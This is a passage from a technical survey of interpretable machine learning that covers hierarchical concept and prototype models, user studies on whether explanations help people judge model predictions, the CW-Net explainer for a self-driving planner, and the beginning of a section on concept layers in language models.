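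Fine classes have a clear advantage over bird attributes as concepts because they are complete. The true fine class determines the coarse one, so the label predictor can be a simple lookup table. Grounding them is the difficult part, because a unit for "ambulance" has to detect something more specific than the label it is supposed to explain.

Even a faithful explanation of this kind may not give people the information they want. Someone who asks why the network chose "vehicle" over "animal" probably expects to hear about wheels. Hase and colleagues point out that wheels are a reason to call an ambulance an automobile, while a siren is a reason to call it an ambulance rather than another automobile. Saying that the network chose "vehicle" because the image shows an ambulance gives neither reason.

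Some categories, however, don't have a shared appearance. Nothing about the shapes of 4 and 8 shows that they are even, so the natural way to tell is to recognise the digit first. "It is even because it is a 4" is therefore a much better explanation than any list of pen strokes.

### Fine classes as concepts in a transformer

Rigotti and colleagues used this digit task to test the Concept Transformer, which they published in 2022. The model predicts whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and its concepts are the ten digits. To compute its attention weights, it compares the image's vector with one stored vector per concept and turns the matches into numbers γ that add up to 1. Each concept c also has a fixed contribution β to the score of every class i:

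score for class i = γ₁(x)·β₁ᵢ + γ₂(x)·β₂ᵢ + … + γ_k(x)·β_kᵢ

A model might have three concepts, "baby", "boy" and "bus", that contribute 4, 4 and −2 to the class "people". If a photograph gets attention weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for these concepts, the score for "people" is 2.0 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 3.4, and the explanation is "people, because it is a baby". Swapping the weights for "baby" and "boy" leaves the score at 3.4 but changes the explanation to "people, because it is a boy".

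To make the weights match the names, training adds a penalty on the squared difference between the attention weights and the correct ones. For a photograph of a boy, the correct weights are 1 for "boy" and 0 for everything else. The penalty requires a fine-grained label for each training image.

The Concept Transformer uses the same stored concept vectors for every image. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2023) computes them from each image instead. A set of "slots" compete for the parts of the image, and each slot combines the features it captures into a concept vector, so the vector for "boy" can adapt to the particular photograph. This also means the network computes the contributions, β, afresh for each image, so β is no longer a fixed table that someone can inspect once. Hong and colleagues call the explanations faithful by design because the class score is exactly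 the weighted sum, but like the concept embeddings described earlier, a vector computed from the image can carry information beyond the concept it is named after.

The model comparison used CIFAR-100, with the 100 fine classes as concepts and the 20 coarse classes as labels. For the two transformers with concepts, fine accuracy is the share of images for which the correct concept gets the most attention.

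| Model | Fine accuracy | Coarse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer (ViT-Tiny) | – | 86.2% |
| Hierarchical Model | 71.2% | 84.7% |
| DL2 | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4% | 85.4% |
| Concept Transformer | 73.3% | 92.1% |
| Concept-Centric Transformer, basic slots | 80.3% | 92.6% |
| Concept-Centric Transformer, I-SA slots | 83.3% | 92.8% |
| Concept-Centric Transformer, BO-QSA slots | 83.4% | 93.0% |

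DL2 and MultiplexNet train the network to follow logical rules, such as that the fine probabilities in a group should add up to nearly 0 or 1. Models that predict only the coarse class did no better than the ordinary transformer. A standard convolutional network reached 83.2%, five prototype networks reached between 81.7% and 83.9%, and another concept model, BotCL, reached 56.9%. The backbones differ, so only the models that use ViT-Tiny (the ordinary transformer and the four models with concepts) can be compared closely. Among these, using fine labels and concepts was associated with a gain of six or seven points in coarse accuracy.

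The two columns also give a lower limit on how often the label is right but the explanation is wrong. The Concept Transformer got the coarse class right for 92.1% of the images but the fine class right for only 73.3%. So for at least 18.8% of the images, it chose the right coarse class but gave the most attention to the wrong fine class. This is about one in five of its correct coarse labels. For the best Concept-Centric Transformer, the figure is at least 9.6% of the images, or about one in ten correct coarse labels.

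Hong and colleagues show two of these cases. The Concept Transformer correctly labelled a boy as one of the "people", but gave the most attention to "baby". It also put a shark in the right group while giving the most attention to "ray". These explanations may be faithful to the calculation, because attention to "baby" raised the score for "people". But they describe the photographs wrongly, and checking only the coarse labels won't reveal the error.

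### Why the coarse label can't correct the fine one

Hong and colleagues suspect that the Concept Transformer reaches high coarse accuracy without forming sound concepts. Part of the reason may lie in the coarse label itself, which gives training no way to prefer the true fine class over the others in its group. To see this, suppose a network adds up fine probabilities and learns only from coarse labels. If a training photograph has the label "vehicle", its loss is

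loss = −log P, where P = p(ambulance) + p(pickup) + p(sports car)

The derivative of the loss with respect to each fine probability pᵢ is

−1/P for each of the three vehicles, and 0 for the wine bottle

With P = 0.65, this is −1.54 for the ambulance, the pickup and the sports car alike. Grcić, Gadetsky and Brbić derive this result in *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) and conclude that the coarse loss separates fine classes only when they belong to different groups.

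In practice a network doesn't adjust its probabilities directly. It adjusts raw scores, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. For the raw score sᵢ of a vehicle, the derivative is

∂loss/∂sᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ/P

This comes to −0.16 for the ambulance, −0.13 for the pickup and −0.05 for the sports car. The three are no longer equal, but the differences don't help identify the vehicle. Training raises the ambulance's score the most because the ambulance already had the highest probability. It would do the same if the photograph showed a pickup, so the coarse label can reinforce a wrong guess.

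A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model predicts the right label from the wrong concepts. Each coarse group in CIFAR-100 contains five fine classes, and a network could give each class any of the five names without changing the coarse label. For example, it could label every person a "baby" and still classify them all correctly as people. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to name the classes in one group, all with perfect coarse accuracy, but only one names every class correctly.

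In principle, fine labels rule out these shortcuts because they penalize a network for calling a boy a baby. Hong and colleagues trained both of their transformers with fine labels, so the coarse loss's failure to penalize such mistakes can't be the whole explanation for the transformers' errors. Babies and boys also look alike in such small photographs, but only the penalty on attention discourages confusing them.

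Grcić and colleagues tried to learn fine classes without fine labels. Their method, FALCON, adds terms to the coarse loss. One group of terms encourages the network to assign similar images in the same coarse class to the same fine class, and to do so confidently. Another spreads the images over all the fine classes. On CIFAR-100, the full method reached a fine accuracy of 59.6%, compared with 74.5% for a network trained on the true fine labels. Without the terms for similarity and confidence, accuracy fell to 22.9%, close to the 20% that a model would get by always finding the right coarse class and then guessing among its five fine classes.

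These figures are generous. FALCON's classes don't have names, so Grcić and colleagues matched each learned class to a true one in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. A user who needs an explanation that uses the word "ambulance" would still have to find out which learned class corresponds to ambulances.

Training with two different groupings of the same fine classes may make shortcuts harder. In another experiment, Grcić and colleagues regrouped CIFAR-100's classes, replacing "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" with "personal vehicles" and "transit vehicles". They labelled half of the training images by the standard grouping and half by the new one. FALCON reached 56.0% or 56.6% when trained on one half alone, and 61.5% when trained on both. Some of this gain came from having twice as many images, but part of it remained when they kept the number of images equal. If two fine classes share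 a group in one scheme but not in the other, a network can't confuse them without getting some coarse labels wrong.

### Networks can separate classes that nobody labelled

The derivation describes what the loss rewards, but a network may learn more than that. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog" and "cat and ship", and trained standard networks on the five labels. Networks trained for long enough tend to map all training images with the same label to almost the same point in latent space. These networks did too, so the images formed five tight clusters.

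Inside each cluster, however, the two original classes were still separate. Yang and colleagues used an automatic method to split each cluster in two, then trained a linear classifier on the network's latent vectors to predict the ten resulting labels. The classifier recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on new images, matching the accuracy of a network trained on all ten labels from the start. The structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

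A network trained on coarse labels still represents the differences within a group. Images of dogs resemble one another more than they resemble airplanes, and the network preserves this resemblance even though the loss doesn't require it. The same structure may explain how well FALCON's extra terms work.

The result is of limited help in explaining predictions. The pairs made the task easy, because an airplane and a dog are far easier to tell apart than a baby and a boy. The clusters also have no names. More importantly, the network can choose the coarse label without using the difference between dogs and airplanes. That difference is the small variation left after the network has pulled both towards the same point, and the five-way classifier gives both the same label regardless. The latent space may contain enough information to recognise an ambulance while the prediction "vehicle" depends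 on entirely different information.

### Separate prototypes for each level

Another approach gives the coarse class reasons of its own. Hase and colleagues' HPnet, short for hierarchical prototype network, extends ProtoPNet to a tree of classes. It has a set of prototypes and a linear label predictor for every branching point in the tree, and it scores resemblance much as ProtoPNet does. One set of prototypes separates vehicles from animals, weapons and everyday objects. Another set separates ambulances from pickups and sports cars, and the network uses it only for that choice. The probability of a fine class is then a product:

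P(ambulance | x) = P(vehicle | x) · P(ambulance | vehicle, x)

In the opening example this would be 0.65 × 0.46 = 0.30. The numbers are the same as before, but the network computes them in the opposite order. It gets the 0.65 for "vehicle" from prototypes of vehicles in general, which a person can look at, rather than from the ambulance, the pickup and the sports car.

One vehicle prototype in the trained model seemed to represent wheels and wheel arches, and it responded to both pickups and sports cars. Two odd ambulance prototypes responded to less specific features, one to red or other coloured patterns on white and the other to lettering, including on wine bottles. A prototype that matches wine bottles might cause errors in a flat model, but it does little harm in HPnet as long as the vehicle prototypes have already ruled wine bottles out, because it only has to distinguish ambulances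 from two other vehicles.

Hase and colleagues trained the models on 15 ImageNet classes and then tested them on those classes and on 15 others from the same coarse groups.

| Model | Fine accuracy | Coarse accuracy | Coarse accuracy on unseen fine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (VGG-16) | 82.2% | 92.8% | 62.3% |
| Flat prototype network | 81.6% | 92.6% | 60.2% |
| HPnet | 82.6% | 93.6% | 62.2% |

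An appendix to the paper gives slightly different figures for the flat network, such as 80.7% instead of 81.6%. Each figure is an average over five models. Every HPnet started from the best of the ordinary networks, which had a fine accuracy of 84.9%. Adding the hierarchy of prototypes lowered that accuracy by 2.3 points, although the averages make it look as if the prototypes caused no loss.

Having separate reasons for a broad category helps explain predictions for unseen classes. HPnet was not trained on forklifts, but it gave one a 0.999 probability of being a vehicle. The prototype that contributed most to the score matched a wheel, and the top four together contributed 74%. A model that can only derive "vehicle" from known fine classes would have had to explain the forklift wrongly, as an ambulance, a pickup or a sports car.

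HPnet also made confident mistakes, such as classifying a revolver, another unseen class, as an everyday object with a probability of 0.992. The three strongest prototypes of everyday objects contributed 3.04, 2.38 and 1.47 to the score. Hase and colleagues argue that the prototypes help to diagnose such an error, since a developer can look at training images that resemble the prototypes and decide what data to add. That is plausible, but they didn't try it. Overall, the model recognised only 53% of revolvers as weapons and 61% of forklifts as vehicles.

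The prototypes also sometimes matched images from other classes. For each prototype, Hase and colleagues found the five test images whose parts matched it most closely. On average, 76% to 79% of these images belonged to the prototype's own class, depending on how they trained the model. The problems with ordinary prototypes, such as boxes that leave out pixels the score depends on, presumably apply at every level of the tree.

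### Separate concepts for each level

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with named concepts. Its model, HIL-CBM, has two concept layers on one image network, each with its own label predictor. One layer contains general concepts such as "has four legs", from which the model predicts "dog". The other contains specific concepts such as black and white fur, from which it predicts "border collie". GPT-4 proposes the concepts and CLIP supplies the training scores, as in other label-free models. Where a dataset has no coarse classes, GPT-4 also creates them, and it sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 groups.

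This design allows the model to predict "cat" and "golden retriever" for the same photograph, so Xie and colleagues add a semantic consistency loss. The loss converts the scores from both levels into a single probability distribution and penalises the model unless the probability is concentrated on the correct coarse and fine classes together. With this loss, the fine prediction belonged to the predicted coarse class for 84.4% of ImageNet photographs, up from 80.8%, though the two levels still contradicted each other for about one in six. On birds, the figure rose from 87.5% to 89.6%.

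The concept layers are also trained with a visual consistency loss, which grows with the difference between the saliency maps for the general and specific concepts. Xie and colleagues reason that, for an image of a dog, both layers should concentrate on the dog. This is sensible for keeping the background out of the explanation, but it may work against the purpose of having two levels. If wheels show that something is a vehicle and a siren shows that it is an ambulance, the two maps should differ.

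The table compares HIL-CBM with an earlier label-free model, which predicts only fine classes, and with an ordinary classifier that predicts both broad and fine classes without concepts. All of them use convolutional backbones and label predictors whose weights are mostly zero.

| Dataset | Fine: HIL-CBM | Fine: label-free CBM | Coarse: HIL-CBM | Coarse: ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
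| CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 65.1% | 73.6% | 72.4% |
| CUB | 75.4% | 74.3% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Places365 | 47.6% | 43.7% | 57.9% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 72.0% | 81.5% | 82.5% |

At the fine level, HIL-CBM was more accurate than the label-free model on every dataset. Extra concepts don't explain this, because giving the label-free model as many concepts as HIL-CBM has in total improved it by less than 0.2 points on the two datasets that Xie and colleagues tried. At the coarse level, the ordinary classifier did better on three of the four datasets.

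Another result from the same paper fits less well with the idea of separate evidence. Xie and colleagues also checked how often the fine prediction belonged to the true coarse class, which is the same as predicting the coarse class by looking up which one contains the most likely fine class. On ImageNet this was right 87.8% of the time, against 81.5% for the part of the model built to predict coarse classes. On birds it was right 84.3% of the time, against 83.1%. A user who wants the most accurate coarse label would therefore do better with "dog, because it is a border collie" than with the coarse predictor, whose explanation describes how the model reached a less accurate answer.

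Part of the gap may come from the concepts. GPT-4 proposed only 366 general concepts for ImageNet, and a group such as "dog" may vary too much for a short list of general features to capture. Xie and colleagues left out even broader categories such as "animal" because the concepts for those tend to be properties like "alive" that a photograph doesn't show.

Xie and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate explanations of 35 ImageNet photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 for how much the explanation helped them understand the classification and 3.38 for whether it was accurate, compared with 2.85 and 2.84 for the label-free model. The raters could judge whether a concept fitted the photograph but not whether the network had used it, so their ratings measure plausibility. Xie and colleagues report no test of whether each concept unit detects the concept it is named after.

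Having two levels makes some corrections easier. If the model gets both classes wrong, a person can correct the coarse class, and the model then chooses again from the fine classes inside it. For example, someone who doesn't know a dog's breed can still tell the model that it is a dog, which rules out all the cats. So far the evidence for this consists of examples, and Xie and colleagues say that they know of no fair way to measure it.

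### What has to hold before the fine class counts as a reason

A developer who wants to explain coarse classes by fine ones needs fine labels during training, since a network can't learn the right names for the fine classes from coarse labels. Training on fine labels may also improve coarse accuracy, but not always. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2026) compared the coarse accuracy of pairs of small networks, one trained on fine labels and the other on coarse labels. The network trained on fine labels predicted the coarse class by adding up the probabilities of the fine classes inside it. It tended to do better than the other network when there were few training images for the size of the network, and worse when there were many.

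The effect of training on fine labels also depended on how the classes were grouped. It consistently gave higher accuracy when one coarse class combined cats with trucks and the other combined dogs with cars, but never when the coarse classes were animals and vehicles. Pirovano and colleagues explain this by the boundaries each task requires. Features such as paws and wheels are enough to separate animals from vehicles, so learning to tell cats from dogs is extra work. In the mixed grouping, the network has to tell them apart anyway. They tested only small, simple networks, so the result may not carry over to large pretrained ones.

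If so, a fine class is most likely to be the network's real reason when the members of the broad category share no common appearance, as with even digits. For natural categories such as vehicles, which people usually want explained, the network can more easily predict the category without first identifying the fine class. Requiring it to identify "ambulance" first makes the explanation true of the model but may reduce accuracy.

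Training with fine labels doesn't guarantee correct reasons, as the Concept Transformer shows, so evaluations have to report fine accuracy alongside coarse accuracy. The most useful measure would be the share of correct coarse predictions whose stated fine class is wrong. Subtracting fine accuracy from coarse accuracy gives only a minimum for this share. The share should be computed from the model's actual explanations, because a model that adds up fine-class probabilities can predict the correct coarse class while its top fine class is misleading, as in the opening example. Leakage is also possible here if the label predictor is learned and receives exact fine probabilities.

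When the fine class is uncertain, the explanation could list several possible classes. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives a set of concepts with a guaranteed maximum error rate. The method scores how badly the model's concept predictions fit the truth on a separate collection of labelled images, then sets a limit that most of those scores fall within. With 99 labelled images and an allowed error rate of 10%, the limit is the 90th-lowest score. For a new image, the method keeps every answer whose score is within the limit, and the true answer will be among them at least 90% of the time.

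This could turn "a vehicle, because it is an ambulance" into "a vehicle, because it is an ambulance or a pickup" when applied to fine classes. If every class in the set is a vehicle, the reader can accept the coarse label without relying on a doubtful choice between them. The guarantee holds on average over images, so it may fail more often for some classes than for others. It also assumes that new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it doesn't cover images of forklifts if the labelled images included none.

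A model with a fixed list of fine classes therefore also needs a test on classes outside the list. The test has to check whether the model can withhold the fine class. Coarse accuracy doesn't check this, because it counts "a vehicle, because it is a pickup" as correct for a forklift. Hase and colleagues trained a separate detector to decide whether an image in a known coarse class belongs to one of the known fine classes. On an equal mix of familiar classes and classes that neither the detector nor the network had seen, the detector was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

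## Do the explanations help people judge a model?

People who see an explanation usually want to know whether they can act on the prediction. A user study can test whether the explanation helps them by measuring whether they predict the model's behaviour better, make better decisions with its help, or trust its right answers more than its wrong ones. Such a study can't show whether the explanation is faithful, because participants, like the people who rated HIL-CBM's explanations, see only the explanation and not how the network chose its label.

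To test whether people's trust in a model is justified, researchers need to measure both how often people accept its right predictions and how often they accept its wrong ones (over-reliance). An explanation that raises both rates equally makes people more trusting but no better at telling which predictions are right.

### Accepting wrong predictions

For *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned 50 to each of 19 studies. In one type of study, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for a single prediction, then said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names so participants had to rely on the explanation. For ProtoPNet, participants rated how similar the matched image parts looked.

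Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 60 people per dataset. Their paper, *EPIC*, introduced a post-hoc method that finds prototypes in a trained network without changing its predictions. They compared it with InfoDisent, which adds a new final stage to a pretrained network. The table shows both teams' results on CUB photographs. Grad-CAM and BagNet use heat maps instead of prototypes.

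| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| InfoDisent | 80.7% | 57.3% |
| EPIC | 61.1% | 70.6% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet's explanations helped somewhat, since people accepted right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With ProtoTree the difference was only three points, and Kim and colleagues could not conclude that participants did better than chance. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree, so confusion about decision trees doesn't explain this result. EPIC did worst, because on birds people accepted its wrong predictions more often than its right ones. On ImageNet photographs, they accepted 63.7%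 of its right predictions and 55.3% of its wrong ones.

Even ProtoPNet's 20 points would help little in practice. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 800 are right. At the rates in the table, people would accept 586 of the right predictions and 107 of the wrong ones. About 85% of the predictions they accepted would be right, compared with 80% if they accepted everything. They would also reject 307 predictions, 214 of which were right.

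In a harder test, Kim and colleagues showed participants explanations for four classes next to the same photograph and asked which class was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network had classified the bird correctly, participants chose the right class 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with Grad-CAM. When the network was wrong, participants using Grad-CAM chose the right class only 26.4% of the time. The study has no corresponding result for the prototype networks, so it can't show whether prototypes help people find the right answer when the network is wrong.

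The conditions were also unlike real use. The researchers simplified the explanations. With ProtoTree, for example, participants saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves. Few participants would have known the bird species, and an expert who could see the predicted name might notice mistakes that they missed.

### Following the arithmetic without seeing the resemblance

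Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that Kim and colleagues asked people for ratings on vague scales, hid the similarity scores and used rectangles that often covered more than the matched area. Instead of using rectangles, Davoodi and colleagues outlined the most active part of the heat map. They trained networks on images of birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives, and gave Mechanical Turk workers three tasks.

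In the first task, people judged whether a prototype showed a relevant, identifying part of its subject. In the second, they judged whether a prototype and the part it matched showed the same thing. In both tasks, they saw two examples at a time and could choose either, both or neither. In the third, they predicted which class the network had chosen.

| Network | Acceptable prototype | Convincing match | Class predicted correctly |
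|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |

People found most prototypes acceptable on their own but fewer than half of the matches convincing, even though the researchers had picked the most important prototypes for each image. Similarity in the network's latent space again differed from similarity as people see it. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a network can classify an image correctly as long as the image is closer to the right class's prototypes than to the others, even if they look very different. TesNet, for example, reached about 88% accuracy on the animal photographs with only seven prototypes, one per class, although its matches looked very dissimilar.

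The high scores in the last column show that people can follow ProtoPNet's arithmetic, which is an advantage over a black box, but not that the prototype pictures helped them. Participants saw the ten strongest prototypes, how strong each was relative to the first, and a number for the class it belonged to, so they could have predicted the class by comparing the numbers without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool is harder to follow because each of its prototypes can belong to several classes.

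The researchers also used only images for which the ten prototypes alone led the network to the same class as the full set. ProtoPool passed this check for 12% of its decisions, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised this to 39%. The check is lenient because it removes the other prototypes from the calculation. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* considers the worst values that similarities to the unlisted prototypes could take, and so requires much longer lists.

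People predict the network's choice less well when they have to judge the explanations themselves. Borycki and colleagues showed participants the explanations for a network's two leading classes and asked which one it had chosen. With EPIC's explanations, participants answered correctly 55% of the time on birds. The paper also lists results from earlier studies, which were 67.9% for LucidPPN, 60.0% for PIP-Net and 51.5% for ProtoPNet, the last of which is indistinguishable from guessing. The class numbers and relative scores probably account for much of the difference between ProtoPNet's 51.5% here and its 96.0% in the other study.

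### Making decisions with concept scores

Predicting a model's answer is useful mainly if it leads to better decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested decisions directly with 705 people recruited online. Of these, 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified birds as one of two species of sparrow. Each person made ten decisions without feedback, and the model was right about eight of the ten items.

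The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw only the model's label. The third saw the label and which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a sparrow. The fourth could switch concepts on or off and see whether the label changed.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
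|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On both tasks, people who were shown concepts did significantly better than people who had no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the label. The model alone was right 80% of the time, and the best groups improved on that by only about three percentage points.

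Average accuracy can rise without people becoming better judges. In a choice between two classes, suppose someone agrees with the model a fraction a of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, that person's accuracy is

0.8·a + 0.2·(1 − a)

Raising a from 0.7 to 0.8 raises accuracy from 62% to 68%, although the person is no better at recognising errors. Researchers therefore need to look separately at the items the model got wrong.

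On those emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This is some of the best evidence that concepts can reduce over-reliance, though it was only just significant (p = 0.047). The bird results suggest the opposite. When the model was right, people with fixed concepts were right 90% of the time, compared with 74% for people without help. But the rounded averages imply that when the model was wrong, people without help were right roughly 70% of the time and people with fixed concepts only about half the time. People with adjustable concepts were right 60% of the time. None of the differences when the model was wrong was significant, and each person saw only two such birds, but over-reliance would produce this pattern. Most people have experience of suspicious emails, which may have made it easier to reject a bad explanation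 in the email task.

People changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correct ones. On birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones, and on emails, 22% and 9%. Bird decisions were right 88% of the time when people changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On emails, changing concepts made no significant difference to accuracy.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the adjustable group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). But the groups compared are then no longer randomly assigned, and people who try out the concepts may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of participant did not produce a comparable improvement on emails. That makes carefulness less likely to be the whole explanation, but doesn't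 rule it out.

The quality of the concepts may explain part of the difference between the tasks. Two researchers independently labelled the concepts in each item, and agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels. If people can't agree whether an email has an "operational tone", participants have little basis for correcting the model. The researchers also picked bird photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. This avoids a familiar problem with CUB but makes the test easier than ordinary use.

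Wrong concepts can make people reject a right answer. In an exploratory analysis of the bird task, people shown fixed concepts tended to reject correct labels more often as concept errors increased, while people who could change the concepts did not. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither group's trend was significant on its own, so the result needs a larger test.

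Being able to intervene may also affect trust. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that interventions often increased trust in a model, though this trust was sometimes misplaced. Bogani and colleagues point out that the paper's study of non-experts had only 13 people per condition and used the card game Blackjack. In their own studies, overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who changed concepts gave the model lower ratings on one question, whether it could outperform a novice.

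### Explaining a self-driving car

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car during tests and has to judge the system while the car is moving. The concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, is meant to help by explaining the car's planner, the neural network that receives sensor data and chooses the car's path. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) described CW-Net in a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

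The method turns an existing planner into something close to a post-hoc concept bottleneck model:

1. The researchers freeze the trained planner, which already converts the sensor data into an internal summary of the scene.
2. They add a layer that turns this summary into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. They add a new final stage that uses the concepts to choose the car's path, and train it to copy the original planner's decisions.

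The copying keeps the driving nearly the same. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading algorithms. The car displays the concepts while it drives.

Tomov, who works at the self-driving company Motional, calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage acts only on the concepts. As with any concept bottleneck, this design ensures that the concept scores determine the driving, but not that the "close to cyclist" score detects cyclists. The argument also holds only for the car with CW-Net installed. CW-Net imitates the original planner, so Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a model applies when it is used to explain that planner.

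MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* attributes the concepts' accuracy in many settings to training on 130 million labelled scenes. But The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published validation results still contain concept errors. If the car drives almost exactly like the original despite these errors, the concept scores may carry other information that the final stage uses. Neither Tomov nor MIT AeroAstro describes a test for such leakage.

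The strongest evidence for the explanations comes from two incidents. In the first, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped there. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. Although wrong about the road, the concept apparently described the planner accurately, and people could use it to predict that the car would stop there with or without the cone.

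In the second, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the driver reasonably assumed that the planner was avoiding the cyclist. The concept display indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis, which did not depend on the display, confirmed that a separate emergency system had been braking and that, according to MIT AeroAstro, the planner's chosen path would have led to a collision. Without the explanation, the driver would have kept expecting the planner to slow down for cyclists.

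These are individual cases, and Motional deliberately used an early planner with known gaps. In a larger online test, people without special training watched real driving situations from Las Vegas and predicted what the car would do. MIT AeroAstro reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved their predictions. It is still unclear how useful the display would be in an emergency. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers tested only a limited set of situations and one type of planner, and that they say drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities.

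### When an explanation exposes a mistake

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that explanations made it easier for people to predict when a program driving a simulated racing car would fail. The study compared two groups of 25 people, one of which saw prototypes of situations that had guided the program. Seeing the prototypes did not increase people's overall confidence.

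The driving studies may look more favourable than the bird studies partly because the task is easier to check. Almost anyone can see that a road contains no stopped vehicle, and a safety driver also knows what a car should do about a cyclist. Someone who doesn't know sparrows has to learn what a "warm-colored eyebrow" looks like before noticing that the model is wrong about it, and a prototype gives them no named property to check.

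For a person to catch a model's error, the error also has to appear in the explanation. If a model labels a parrot a falcon because it failed to detect green wings, a person can see the green wings and reject the label. But if every displayed concept is correct and the mistake comes from the label predictor or from leaked information, the person sees only accurate statements about the bird, which may make the wrong label more convincing.

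Over-reliance also occurs with other kinds of explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with written reasons. The reasons increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% of the time without reasons, 37.7% with them). The effect of the reasons also did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, so there is no good evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

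People still want explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over a model with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. After finishing the task, participants rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8, close to "good". They lowered that rating to 3.5 when they saw how many answers they had got right.

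## Can a language model explain its output through a concept layer?

An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, but a language model predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, each from tens of thousands of possible tokens. A single paragraph can take hundreds of predictions. Nobody can list all the concepts such a model needs, because it may have to write about tax law, football and Python code. However, its last step is much like an image classifier's. A linear layer turns a vector h, the hidden state, into one score per possible token, so developers can put a concept layer just before this linear layer.

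Classifying text is easier, because an ordinary concept bottleneck model can do it. For example, it might label a restaurant review "negative" because of a high score for "slow service". Earlier text bottleneck models trained a linear predictor on concept labels from GPT-4. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that doesn't need GPT-4 to label concepts, which makes it practical for datasets of more than 500,000 texts. The method matched the accuracy of a black-box model. As with images, though, equal accuracy doesn't show that the concepts match their names. The method also extends to generating text.

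Its concepts suit one dataset at a time, such as world, sport, business and technology news for a collection of news articles. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such lists are far too narrow for a model that learns from web pages, code and mathematics. The company's model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and about 33,000 named concepts. *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model's release in February, and the technical report followed in June. The results on Steerling come from the company itself.

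### Where 33,000 concept labels come from

Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in three stages:

1. A program cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically of about 150 tokens. A language model gives each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "video-games" or "how-to".
2. A clustering program sorts the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. A language model helps to discard incoherent groups, names the rest and merges near-duplicates, which leaves 33,732 concepts.
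3. A smaller model learns to assign these concepts to new text and labels all 11 billion chunks of the training data.

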